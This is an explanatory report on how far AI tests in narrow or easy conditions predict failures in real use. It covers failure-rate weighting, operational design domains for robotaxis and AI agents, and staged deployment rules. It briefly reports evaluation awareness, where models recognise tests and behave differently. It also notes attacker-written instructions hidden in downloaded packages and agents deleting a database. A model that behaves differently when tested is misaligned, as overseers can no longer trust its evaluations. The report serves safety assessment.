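# Do AI tests under narrow or easy conditions predict failures in harder ones?

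## What it means for a test to predict a failure

Developers test an AI system before release to judge how it will behave afterwards. The tests usually cover fewer kinds of situation than real use does, and often easier ones. A company may test a driverless taxi on wide, dry suburban roads in daylight and then send it downtown on a wet night. A firm may test a customer-service chatbot on a few hundred clearly written questions, but real customers may write in half-finished sentences and raise two problems at once. Both systems may pass their tests and then fail in use, and the question is how well the test results predict those failures.

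The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI models perform in tests before release and in real use. In one example from medicine, models that scored well on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. But a test can predict one aspect of future failures badly and another well, so it helps to define "predict" before asking whether tests predict failures.

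### The basic terms

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for the European Space Agency's software suppliers, defines a failure as the event in which a system stops delivering its intended service. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as a mile, a task or a conversation turn. A raw count of failures depends on how much people use a system as well as how badly it behaves. A fleet that drives ten times as far will have more crashes even if it drives no worse. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats exposure, meaning how often a system encounters a given kind of situation, as part of what an evaluation measures rather than a later correction.

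Judging whether a test predicts failures means comparing the situations in the test with those in actual use. The test distribution is the set of situations in a test and how often each occurs. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in use. It differs from the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For example, the domain might include rain, but only the profile would include how often it rains. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in testing or training and those in use.

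### How the mix of situations sets the failure rate

The overall failure rate is an average over kinds of situation, weighted by how common each kind is:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_{\text{kinds of situation}} (\text{share of use}) \times (\text{failure rate in that kind})$$

Strigini and Littlewood use this sum for a spacecraft that passes through launch, orbit, re-entry and landing, each with its own chance of failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies the same sum to single inputs. The model either answers each input correctly or fails on it, so its failure probability is the total frequency of the inputs it gets wrong.

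Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 ordinary cases and once in 5 hard ones. If hard cases make up 2% of use, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.00498, or about 0.5%. If they make up 20% of use, it is 0.80 × 0.001 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.0408, or about 4.1%. A test on ordinary cases alone gives 0.1%.

| Share of hard cases | Failures in ordinary cases, per 100,000 | Failures in hard cases, per 100,000 | Overall rate |
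|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the test) | 100 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 98 | 400 | about 0.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 4,000 | about 4.1% |

The 0.1% correctly measures the failure rate in ordinary cases, but it underestimates the failure rate in use by a factor of 5 in one setting and 41 in the other. Testing more ordinary cases would make the 0.1% more precise without correcting this error. The table also shows that hard cases produce four out of five failures even when they are only 2% of use. In that setting, halving the failure rate in ordinary cases would lower the overall rate from 0.50% to 0.45%, while halving it in hard cases would lower the overall rate to 0.30%.

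Small failure rates add up over many tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability as its chance of completing a specified number of future tasks without failure, under a given operational profile. If the tasks are independent, the imaginary system's reliability over 100 ordinary tasks is 90%. It falls to 61% when 2% of the tasks are hard, and to under 2% when 20% are hard.

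*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were the easier kind and 10% the harder kind, it would answer about 87% correctly. With the reverse mix, it would answer about 59% correctly. These users are hypothetical, since nobody measured such mixes in practice, but they show why neither score can be treated as GPT-4o's single accuracy at reading.

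### Rare cases and hard cases

A hard case is one where the system fails much more often than usual, and a rare case is one that seldom occurs in use. Neither property implies the other, though people confuse them because the hard cases they remember are often strange. Heavy rain may be hard for a driverless car, and in some cities it falls every week. A horse on the road is rare, but the car may handle it well by stopping, as it would for any large obstacle. In the worked example, the hard cases are equally hard in both settings, and the only difference is that they are rare in one and not in the other.

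Strigini and Littlewood's manual gives the example of control software that reads a temperature and works quite differently inside one narrow band, which occurs 1% of the time. The testers know that the band is rare, but not whether its failure rate is higher or lower than elsewhere. They have reason to think the rate differs, so leaving the band to chance is unwise. A test of 100 temperatures drawn at random would miss it more than a third of the time. The manual recommends fixing the band's share of test cases at 1%, or higher if failures there seem more likely or more serious, and accounting for the resulting distortion.

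Each kind of situation adds its frequency multiplied by its difficulty to the overall failure rate, so a count of known defects is a poor guide to that rate. Zhao describes an older study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of those faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2. Zhao offers this as an illustration, not a measurement. It also leaves out severity, and a rare fault may still deserve attention if the failure it causes would kill someone.

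### Four things a test might predict

A test might predict the overall failure rate in use, whether that rate will rise or fall from one version of a system to the next, which of two systems is safer, or which kinds of failure will appear. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) score their own forecasts in similar ways. They check whether their list of misbehaviours was complete, whether each known misbehaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates came to the real ones. They do not score predictions of which rival system is safer.

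Predicting the *overall failure rate* places the strictest requirements on a test. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, set out the classical method, in which testers draw cases at random in proportion to the operational profile. The failure rate at the end of testing should then match the rate in the field, as long as nobody changes the software. The test need not copy real use exactly. In their example project, the testers cut repetitive cases to save time and, as a result, saw failures at twice the rate they expected in operation, so they divided the measured rate by two. Zhao makes the general point that testers may oversample failure-prone cases as much as they like, provided they reweight the results afterwards. They must, however, know how the test distribution relates to the operational profile.

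A test can predict the *direction of change* without measuring failure rates accurately. One that overstates every rate tenfold will still show correctly that a new version is better than the old. But a test can get the direction wrong when the new version improves in some situations and gets worse in others. Suppose an update to the imaginary system halves its failures in ordinary cases, to one in 2,000, and raises them in hard cases from one in 5 to one in 4. A test on ordinary cases shows the failure rate cut in half, but in use, with 2% hard cases, the rate rises from 0.50% to 0.55%. Williams and colleagues call accurate rates the most ambitious target, since a forecaster who had them could also work out the direction. The rates would have to be accurate enough, however, because a forecast that may be off by a factor of two cannot settle whether a rate will rise by a tenth.

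Which of two systems is safer can depend on how often they face hard cases. Two versions of one product tend to serve the same users, but two rival products may not, which makes them harder to compare. Suppose a competitor fails once in 200 ordinary cases and once in 10 hard ones. On the ordinary test it fails five times as often as the system above. It is still worse when 2% of cases are hard, at 0.69% against 0.50%, but clearly better when 20% are hard, at 2.4% against 4.1%. The order flips when hard cases make up just under 4% of use, so we can't say which system is safer without specifying where and for whom. Lin and colleagues warn that the records companies keep for monitoring or for regulators can be good at revealing incidents and still be unfit for ranking the companies.

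Even when the test conditions are fixed, a model's score depends partly on chance, through the choice of questions. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. On one science benchmark, some pairs of models could differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because an estimate for the wider population has to allow for the chance that other questions would have favoured the other model.

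*Which kinds of failure will appear.* A developer who has seen an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files or code) delete a database can build a safeguard or a recovery plan. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the kinds of failure that no test has yet shown. It measures this risk as the probability, given every failure seen so far, that the next case produces a new kind of failure. Under the paper's assumptions, this probability never rises as testing continues, because each kind of failure that testing discovers is no longer unknown.

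That number is separate from the failure rate. A chatbot that gets every tenth date wrong in the same way fails often but may have almost no new kinds of failure left to find, while most of the ways a system can fail may still be undiscovered even if it has hardly ever failed. Even if the chance of a new kind of failure is only 1 in 10,000 per case, a service that handles a million cases a day will almost certainly have one on its first day.

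The same test can therefore do well in one of these senses and badly in another, often by design. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix the underlying faults, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as though it were already in use and estimates how well it will perform. A debug test made up of the most adversarial prompts possible may uncover a dozen kinds of failure without showing how often any of them will occur. A random sample of everyday requests can estimate the overall failure rate almost correctly but miss a rare failure that would make the news.

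### Where the gap comes from

A system may fail more often in use than in testing for three reasons. Known situations may have become more frequent, which changes their shares in the sum above. New situations may have appeared, which adds a kind of situation that the test left out. Or the system itself may have changed, which changes the failure rates within the kinds.

A change in shares is the easiest of these to handle. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, calls it subpopulation shift, meaning that every group in the test was already present in training and only the proportions differ. Strigini and Littlewood point out that testers then don't need to run new tests. If the failure rate within each kind of situation stays the same and the testers know the new proportions, they can calculate the new overall rate. If they don't know the proportions, they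 can still calculate a range, which for the imaginary system is 0.1% to 20%. Both calculations require that the testers measured the hard cases separately, because a single overall average cannot be reweighted.

The sum can't be completed for new situations, because nobody has measured the failure rate in them. *WILDS* includes examples of these, such as medical images from a hospital that supplied no training data and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Real shifts tend to combine several kinds of change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows this with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people the model already often got wrong, or kinds of people who were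 rare in West Virginia. Alternatively, people with the same recorded traits might have different chances of having a job in the two states.

That last possibility is awkward because the recorded traits look familiar but the right answer has changed. It is best to treat it as a new situation that fits an old description, since the data left out whatever made the difference. Something similar happens with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer this and behave differently. The same request then creates two different situations, one in testing and one in use, and the rate from one may not carry over to the other.

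Changes to the system are easy to overlook when the product keeps its name. Zhao counts a chatbot's model, standing instructions, retrieved documents, output filters and request routing as parts of the system. Changing any of them can alter the failure rate in situations that nobody has retested. Zhao distinguishes these changes from changes in grading, because a stricter grader raises the measured failure rate even when the system and its users stay the same.

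*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) stresses that many shifts have no effect on a given model and that some improve its performance, so a change in conditions does not by itself show that failures will rise. Several changes also often happen together. A taxi company that opens in a new city in winter, with new software, has changed the mix of familiar situations, added unfamiliar ones and altered the system all at once. If the failure rate then jumps, the company cannot tell from the jump alone which changes caused it. Running the new software on the old test cases would show how much of the increase comes from the software, at least in the situations those cases include.

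## How operational design domains are defined

Developers must write down the situations they built a system for if they are to notice when it meets a new kind. For automated vehicles, that written statement is the operational design domain (ODD). *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent.

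Each feature of a car can have its own ODD. SAE International gives the example of a feature that drives only in dense motorway traffic and needs a human to take over when the traffic clears. Conditions outside an ODD are therefore not always harder. The emptier road may look easier to a human driver, but it is outside this feature's ODD because nobody designed the feature for it.

### Writing a domain down

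ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, sets out how to write an ODD. It drew on the British specification PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI, the British standards body, has since turned that specification into *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

The ISO standard sorts conditions into three classes. Scenery covers everything with a fixed position, such as roads, junctions and special zones. This includes traffic lights, even though they change colour. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, airborne particles and data connections. Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the vehicle itself.

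For each attribute, the developer can permit a value, exclude it or permit it on a condition. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. The limits must be measurable, so "light rain" becomes less than 2.5 mm an hour. A broad entry also includes everything that falls under it, so a careless one can permit far more than anyone tested. For example, permitting "rain" without a limit includes downpours, and permitting a zone includes everything inside it that no other entry excludes.

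A short ODD for an imaginary robotaxi might look like this, with invented limits:

| Class | Permitted | Excluded | Permitted on a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Main roads, distributor roads, local streets and car parks in one mapped district; junctions with traffic lights, junctions without them, and roundabouts | Motorways, tunnels, mobile work zones | School zones, outside school hours |
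| Environment | Daylight, dusk and street-lit night; 0 to 40 °C; dry weather | Snow, fog, rain of 2.5 mm an hour or more | Lighter rain, at up to 40 km/h |
| Moving objects | Cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians; light, medium and heavy traffic; own speed up to 60 km/h | Towing another vehicle | None |

The robotaxi also needs a rule for leaving the domain. ISO expects the vehicle, or a dispatcher, to keep comparing current conditions with the ODD and to detect an approaching boundary early enough to act. The vehicle can then switch to a reduced mode, prompt a human to take over, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition, such as being parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. SAE International distinguishes Level 3 systems, which may rely on a human who is ready to take over, from Level 4 systems, which must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on their own. A driverless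 robotaxi is a Level 4 system. It may operate briefly outside its ODD while reaching that condition, which is sensible because a downpour can start where there is nowhere to stop.

Crossing the boundary can itself be dangerous. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, considers a car that follows another at a safe distance on a dry road. When rain or snow reduces the braking force, the same gap may suddenly be too short, and the car needs time to widen it. Fraunhofer's researchers set thresholds for how hard the car can brake and how long it needs to become safe again. If the car can't meet them, it should make a minimum-risk manoeuvre instead of driving on. Testing separately on dry and wet roads could miss this problem. ISO therefore asks for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should not switch on.

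ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Developers may widen or narrow the ODD as they work, but ISO accepts that no practical ODD can list all of those conditions.

### What a list of conditions leaves out

Even a short list of attributes produces many combinations. The robotaxi's ODD has four types of road, three types of junction, two kinds of weather, three kinds of light, four kinds of road user and three levels of traffic. If each situation has one value from each group, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 864 combinations. Five more yes-or-no attributes, such as whether parked cars block the view, would raise the number to 27,648. Some combinations make no sense, like a roundabout in a small car park, and Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes logical rules to remove them.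 The remaining combinations still need either testing or an argument that testing them is unnecessary.

A claim of "full coverage" therefore depends on whether the tester counts individual values or combinations of them. No group in the example has more than four values, so four well-chosen drives could include every value at least once. The company could then truthfully report that it had tested every listed value, even though it had tested less than half a percent of the combinations.

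The list also leaves out how often each situation occurs, which only the operational profile records, so tests that cover every situation can still give misleading results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers could both include cats and dogs but report 94% and 86% accuracy because they used different mixes of pictures. The mix found in Germany gives 90.7%.

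An automated vehicle can also fail on a rare event well inside its ODD. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid recall the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system kept changing its classification of her, lost the information about her path and did not warn the distracted safety driver. An ODD that permits pedestrians and bicycles includes a person pushing a bicycle, but nothing in it would prompt a tester to try that combination.

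### Adding frequencies

Wiesbrock addresses this by attaching probabilities to the ODD. He starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things in a domain, their properties and their relations. He uses it to divide the domain into classes of situation and assigns each class a probability of occurring. These probabilities form the operational profile that testers need to draw test cases or reweight results.

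A complete table of probabilities is difficult to fill in because the robotaxi's 864 combinations need 863 separate figures (the last follows because they add up to one). Wiesbrock instead asks for the share of each value taken alone, such as how often it rains. This takes only 13 figures for the robotaxi, and many could come from weather records or traffic counts.

Those shares don't determine how often the conditions occur together. Suppose it rains during 10% of the robotaxi's driving, and a cyclist is the nearest road user during 10%. If the two were unrelated, both would happen during 1% of its driving. The true figure could range from zero, if nobody cycles in the rain, to 10%, if people cycle only in the rain. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller describes such a dependency with a function, and an algorithm computes a complete set of probabilities that fits both the function and the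 separate shares. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, including tracks, signals, crossings and weather.

Wiesbrock says the modeller should keep dividing the domain until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. For example, the class "cyclist in light rain" needs splitting if the car nearly always sees cyclists with lights but often misses those without them. He admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough statistical model is better than none. In his earlier experiments on a simple example, even rough models did better than selecting tests to cover combinations.

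Other proposals give less weight to frequencies. Rabe proposes checking whether a dataset contains examples of every scenario in the ODD, has enough of each, and represents the domain without bias. This is a dissertation plan, and he has yet to run the trials on established driving datasets.

It seems best to keep the frequencies of conditions in a separate document from the list of permitted conditions. A robotaxi company may run the same car under the same ODD in January and in June, or in two cities, but it needs new frequencies for each month or city.

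### The network's own domain

In a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference, Ryan and McDermid object to the categories used to define ODDs. People describe a scene with words like "rain" and "pedestrian", but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, about six million for a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Two scenes that fit the same line of an ODD may produce very different arrays, and the network may give the same output for two scenes that no person would confuse. In the paper's example, an image recogniser labelled street art on a building as a bus.

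Testers who choose their cases from a human description may therefore cover everything in it and still miss the regions where the network fails. Ryan and McDermid warn that this gives false confidence, and that a more detailed ODD or more training data would fill only some of the gaps. They also doubt that conditions difficult for people, such as fog, are necessarily the difficult ones for a network. If failures don't follow human categories, Wiesbrock's method of dividing those categories more finely may never produce classes with a uniform failure rate.

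Some researchers propose starting with the human ODD, then probing the trained network to find the domain in which it works. Engineers would translate the gaps between the two domains into terms a safety analyst can use and protect the system against them. They would retrain the network only when a gap is serious and they have no better way to deal with it. The researchers are unsure whether this is feasible. Retraining may also change the network's domain, so the engineers would have to revise their safety measures.

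The objection is weaker the more closely failures follow conditions that people can describe. An ODD that lists darkness and rain is useful for predicting a car's failures if those conditions account for most of them, whatever happens inside the network, but not if most failures come from odd patterns of pixels. Ryan and McDermid give striking examples of a mismatch but do not measure how many failures it causes.

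One reply is to describe the domain through the data the model receives. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) had already proposed this for aviation in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They define the domain by parameters, their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often the values occur. They also give each layer of a system its own ODD. In their example, a take-off component handles speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model, so the learned model's ODD starts at zero feet, and the rest of the component must handle lower altitudes.

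They then classify the data that such a component may meet. Nominal data lie in the interior of the domain and outliers lie beyond it. At an edge case exactly one parameter is at its limit, and feasible corner cases lie where the limits meet. Two further categories are more troublesome because a check of the ranges would not reveal them:

- An *inlier* lands inside the domain through an error. If somebody records 3,000 metres as 3,000 feet, the figure looks normal but is wrong by a factor of more than three.
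- A *novelty* fits every listed parameter but would fall outside the domain if the list were complete. A take-off with ice on the wings would be one, if the list covered only speed and altitude and nobody had designed the component for ice.

The list can also be too narrow. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Unless the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, a requirement is missing, and this would be discovered only in operation.

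This answers Ryan and McDermid well when the model's inputs are a few meaningful numbers, as they are here. For a camera, Kaakai and colleagues suggest parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur. These are closer to what the network receives than "dusk" is, but a few of them can't distinguish most of the images that six million numbers can form. Having a name for novelties also doesn't help an engineer find the missing parameter.

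Another approach is to derive the domain from recorded data. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out that experts can often state the range of one parameter but not how several depend on each other. For example, if the recorded flights of an aircraft are slow at low altitude and fast at high altitude, separate ranges for speed and altitude would also allow fast flight at low altitude, which is not in the data.

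Their method treats each recorded condition as an anchor point. Around each anchor $i$ they place a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions into one score for any new condition $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a new condition scores 0.5 from one anchor and 0.4 from another. Neither score reaches the threshold alone, but the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7, so the condition is inside the ODD. If the engineers know of examples outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bells until those examples score well below the threshold. The threshold is set using data reserved for that purpose and a stated limit on how often the method may wrongly exclude a valid condition.

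Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and one aviation case. The method can find a complicated boundary that an expert would struggle to write down, but people still choose which parameters to record, so the domain omits any they leave out. The boundary encloses conditions similar to those in the data, but a model may not perform well under those conditions. The method also counts how often each condition occurred, but these counts do not affect the shape of the domain.

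### Domains for general-purpose models

A language model that writes poems, summarises contracts and answers medical questions has no obvious ODD. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the safety of such a model cannot be evaluated in general, because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

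Khlaaf would therefore assess a model separately for each intended use. Her list of attributes replaces roads and weather with the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at risk. The list helps an assessor look for hazards systematically. She does not say how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, so her ODDs have the same gap as the robotaxi's.

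*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) proposes a declaration that evaluators write before testing a generative AI system. It has two parts: the operating environment, which records who will use the system, how, and under what assumptions, and the operational envelope, which sets out which behaviour is acceptable. An ODD for a car mostly limits the conditions around the car, while this declaration also limits the system's answers.

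One example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. A requirement that it must not increase the risk of transmission is too vague to test, so the experts divide it into criteria that an assessor can check against a single response. For instance, the chatbot must ask whether a person is vaccinated if it doesn't know. The assessor records "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" for each criterion. Each criterion is weighted by how serious a failure would be, and coverage is the weighted share of criteria that the test exercised. If three criteria have weights of 6, 3 and 1, a test that exercises only the first two has 90% coverage.

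This is more informative than an unexplained claim that a chatbot is safe, since readers can see what the evaluators left out. But the weights measure seriousness, not frequency, so a test could reach 100% coverage with one prompt per criterion without showing how often real users forget to mention their vaccination status.

The same approach could describe a coding agent. Here is a sketch for an imaginary one that fixes bugs inside a company:

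| Attribute | Declared domain | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | File editor, test runner, package installer | Which tool the agent calls |
| Permissions | Read and write in one code repository; no access to customer data | The account's access rights |
| Task length | Up to 200 steps; work that would take a skilled programmer up to two hours | The number of steps, but not the hours in advance |
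| Users | The company's programmers, who review every change | Who logged in and approved, but not how carefully they read |
| Requests | A clear bug report with a failing test | Whether the test fails, but not whether the report is clear |
| Leaving the domain | Undo unfinished changes, stop and report | Whether the files are back in their earlier state |

Tools and permissions are the easiest parts of an operational design domain to specify, because software can block anything that isn't on the allowed list. But an agent with only three tools can still use them in about 3.5 billion different sequences over 20 steps, and permission to use a tool can allow more than it seems to. For example, a test runner executes whatever code the agent has written, so an agent with permission to run tests can do almost anything its account allows.

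A limit on task length is harder to enforce. A counter can stop the agent after 200 steps, but nobody knows for certain beforehand how long a bug would take a person to fix. What looks like a ten-minute correction may turn out to need a redesign, and by then the agent is outside its domain with half the files changed. Stopping at that point is not always as safe as parking a car. If the agent has converted half of a database to a new format, the company may be worse off than if the agent had carried on. The ODD would have to forbid changes that the agent can't undo, or require a person to approve them.

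The hardest attributes to specify are those expressed in ordinary language: what the user wants, whether the request is clear, and what the agent reads as it works. A comment in the code may be out of date, and a downloaded package may contain instructions that an attacker wrote. None of these attributes has a unit of measurement like millimetres of rain per hour. A developer could use a second model to judge whether a request is clear or a file suspicious, but that model would also make mistakes, and more often on some texts than on others. Similarly, Christensen and colleagues excluded neural networks as detectors from their method because such a detector would need its own ODD.

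## How deployment is staged from simple to complex conditions

In staged deployment, a developer first releases a system to a few people or under limited conditions, then widens access as evidence accumulates. Robotaxi companies and AI developers both do this, but outsiders can check the robotaxi companies' steps much more easily.

### From manual driving to public rides

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began manual tests in Philadelphia in the summer of 2025, with people driving the cars, according to Hunt (2026), a reporter for PhillyVoice. This stage lets a company map the streets and record local traffic before its software drives. In December Waymo moved on to autonomous driving with a human driver on board. At this stage a trained person can take over from the software, so many mistakes end in a takeover rather than a crash. As of March 2026, Waymo had not yet run cars in the city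 without a driver on board.

When a company removes the driver, it often carries its own employees first. They can describe problems precisely, and the company can stop the rides without letting down customers. But employees are unusual passengers because they know how the car works. A tourist with suitcases may leave a door half open or ask to stop somewhere no employee would choose.

The service next opens to selected members of the public, and then to everyone. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) describes this last step in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where in September 2026 Waymo began gradually letting in the tens of thousands of people who had signed up. Such an opening can change the operational profile even when the permitted conditions stay the same, because new riders bring new destinations, hours and habits.

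### Adding freeways and snow

Waymo follows a similar order when it adds a new condition to an existing public service. It began commercial service in Phoenix in 2020 and later added freeways there and in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Jacobs reports in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that early-access users could take freeway rides before a wider rollout. Freeways have no pedestrians or complex junctions, but the car must handle merging traffic, sudden braking and exits at higher speeds, and city driving gives it little practice at these. Waymo also worked out freeway procedures with police and state safety agencies.

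For winter weather, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out four steps:

1. *Study the conditions.* Snow can mean a light dusting, a whiteout, slush or patches of ice. Waymo drove tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra.
2. *Adapt the system.* Heaters and cleaning devices keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road, and slows the car when its tyres lose grip.
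3. *Validate it.* Waymo combines driving in snowy cities with closed courses, where a car can lose traction without endangering anyone, and simulations of rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans.
4. *Open the service.* Waymo sets guidelines for the local conditions in which its cars will operate.

Waymo does not say how many snowy miles are enough or what failure rate would keep its cars off the road. It says more than 100 million driverless miles informed its newest system. It has driven less than a thousandth as many snowy miles, so the larger total is weak evidence about driving in snow.

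Hunt reports that during the following winter Waymo was adjusting how it charged cars in freezing temperatures, learning how each city responds to snow, and refining where to drop off passengers when a snowbank was in the way. These problems had little to do with steering or braking, and a closed course would probably have revealed few of them.

### What California requires at each stage

Waymo's own account leaves the decision to move on to Waymo. In California the company must also satisfy the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced revised rules on 28 April 2026. They set these minimum distances for a vehicle that will eventually run without a driver:

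| Application | Cars | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| To test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver |
| To deploy commercially | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver | Another 500,000 miles, without a driver |
| To widen a commercial permit | 25,000 miles of testing, with or without a driver | 250,000 miles of testing, with or without a driver |

The miles must be driven on public roads throughout the operational design domain, but the mileage rule for cars does not require a set share of them in each condition. A company whose domain includes rain could reach the minimum with 49,000 dry miles and 1,000 wet ones, although the DMV could ask for more evidence.

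An applicant must also describe its safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover how the company will use the vehicle, how its tests address known and unknown unsafe scenarios, and how it investigates incidents. For driverless testing and deployment, it must also include the operational design domain and the work of remote staff.

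Before commercial deployment, the company submits its test mileage and the past year's crash reports and hard-braking events. For a driverless system it also reports immobilisations, in which a car stops and needs someone to move it. A hard-braking event is one in which the car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

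The DMV specifies the mileage and documents it requires, but the final standard depends on its judgement. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". An applicant can therefore know that it has driven the required miles without knowing whether the DMV will accept its record.

After deployment, the company needs approval before it widens the service in certain ways. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require an amended permit:

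- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction on conditions
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For each of these, the company must update its safety case and complete the extra test miles. A robotaxi company that wants to add freeways must therefore return to testing, even if it already carries paying passengers on city streets. The DMV can reverse an expansion by cutting the fleet, the area or the hours, or by requiring a test driver in the car again.

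Before it has a deployment permit, a company may start by inviting selected members of the public into test vehicles, as long as nobody pays for the rides. Commercial robotaxi services must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the April rules did not change.

California's rules for autonomous trucks are unusually strict. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* quotes a transport lawyer who calls the state's approach "crawl, walk, run" and contrasts it with less prescriptive rules in at least 26 other states. These rules may not last in their present form. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

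### How developers stage an AI model

Developers often use a new language model internally first, then give access to selected customers or vetted testers, and then release it generally. The model may later get wider permissions. The imaginary coding agent described earlier might first suggest fixes to its developer's own programmers, then to a few customers, then to anyone who pays. Customers might later let it change live software without a person's approval.

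The number of users and the agent's permissions can grow separately. An agent with a million users may only suggest text, while one with ten users may control a company's database. A model's use can also grow much faster than a taxi fleet, because a developer can offer the model to millions of people on the same day without building vehicles.

The choice of early users affects what the developer learns. Security experts search for faults, as in debug testing, while a release to a random 1% of customers shows how often failures occur in ordinary use.

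| Step | Robotaxi in California | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| First trials | DMV permit for autonomous testing on public roads | Usually the developer's decision |
| Selected users | Company chooses the riders; test rides must be free | Developer chooses the users and vets them |
| Public release | Published mileage and required documents; DMV judges the risk | Some developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities; developer usually judges the results |
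| Wider permissions | Seven published changes that need DMV approval | Usually the developer's decision, sometimes the customer's |

The thresholds that AI developers publish mostly concern severe harms, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, rather than everyday reliability. A developer may state which dangerous abilities would delay a release but have no public rule for how many weeks of internal use an agent needs before it can send customers' emails.

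### The argument for staging

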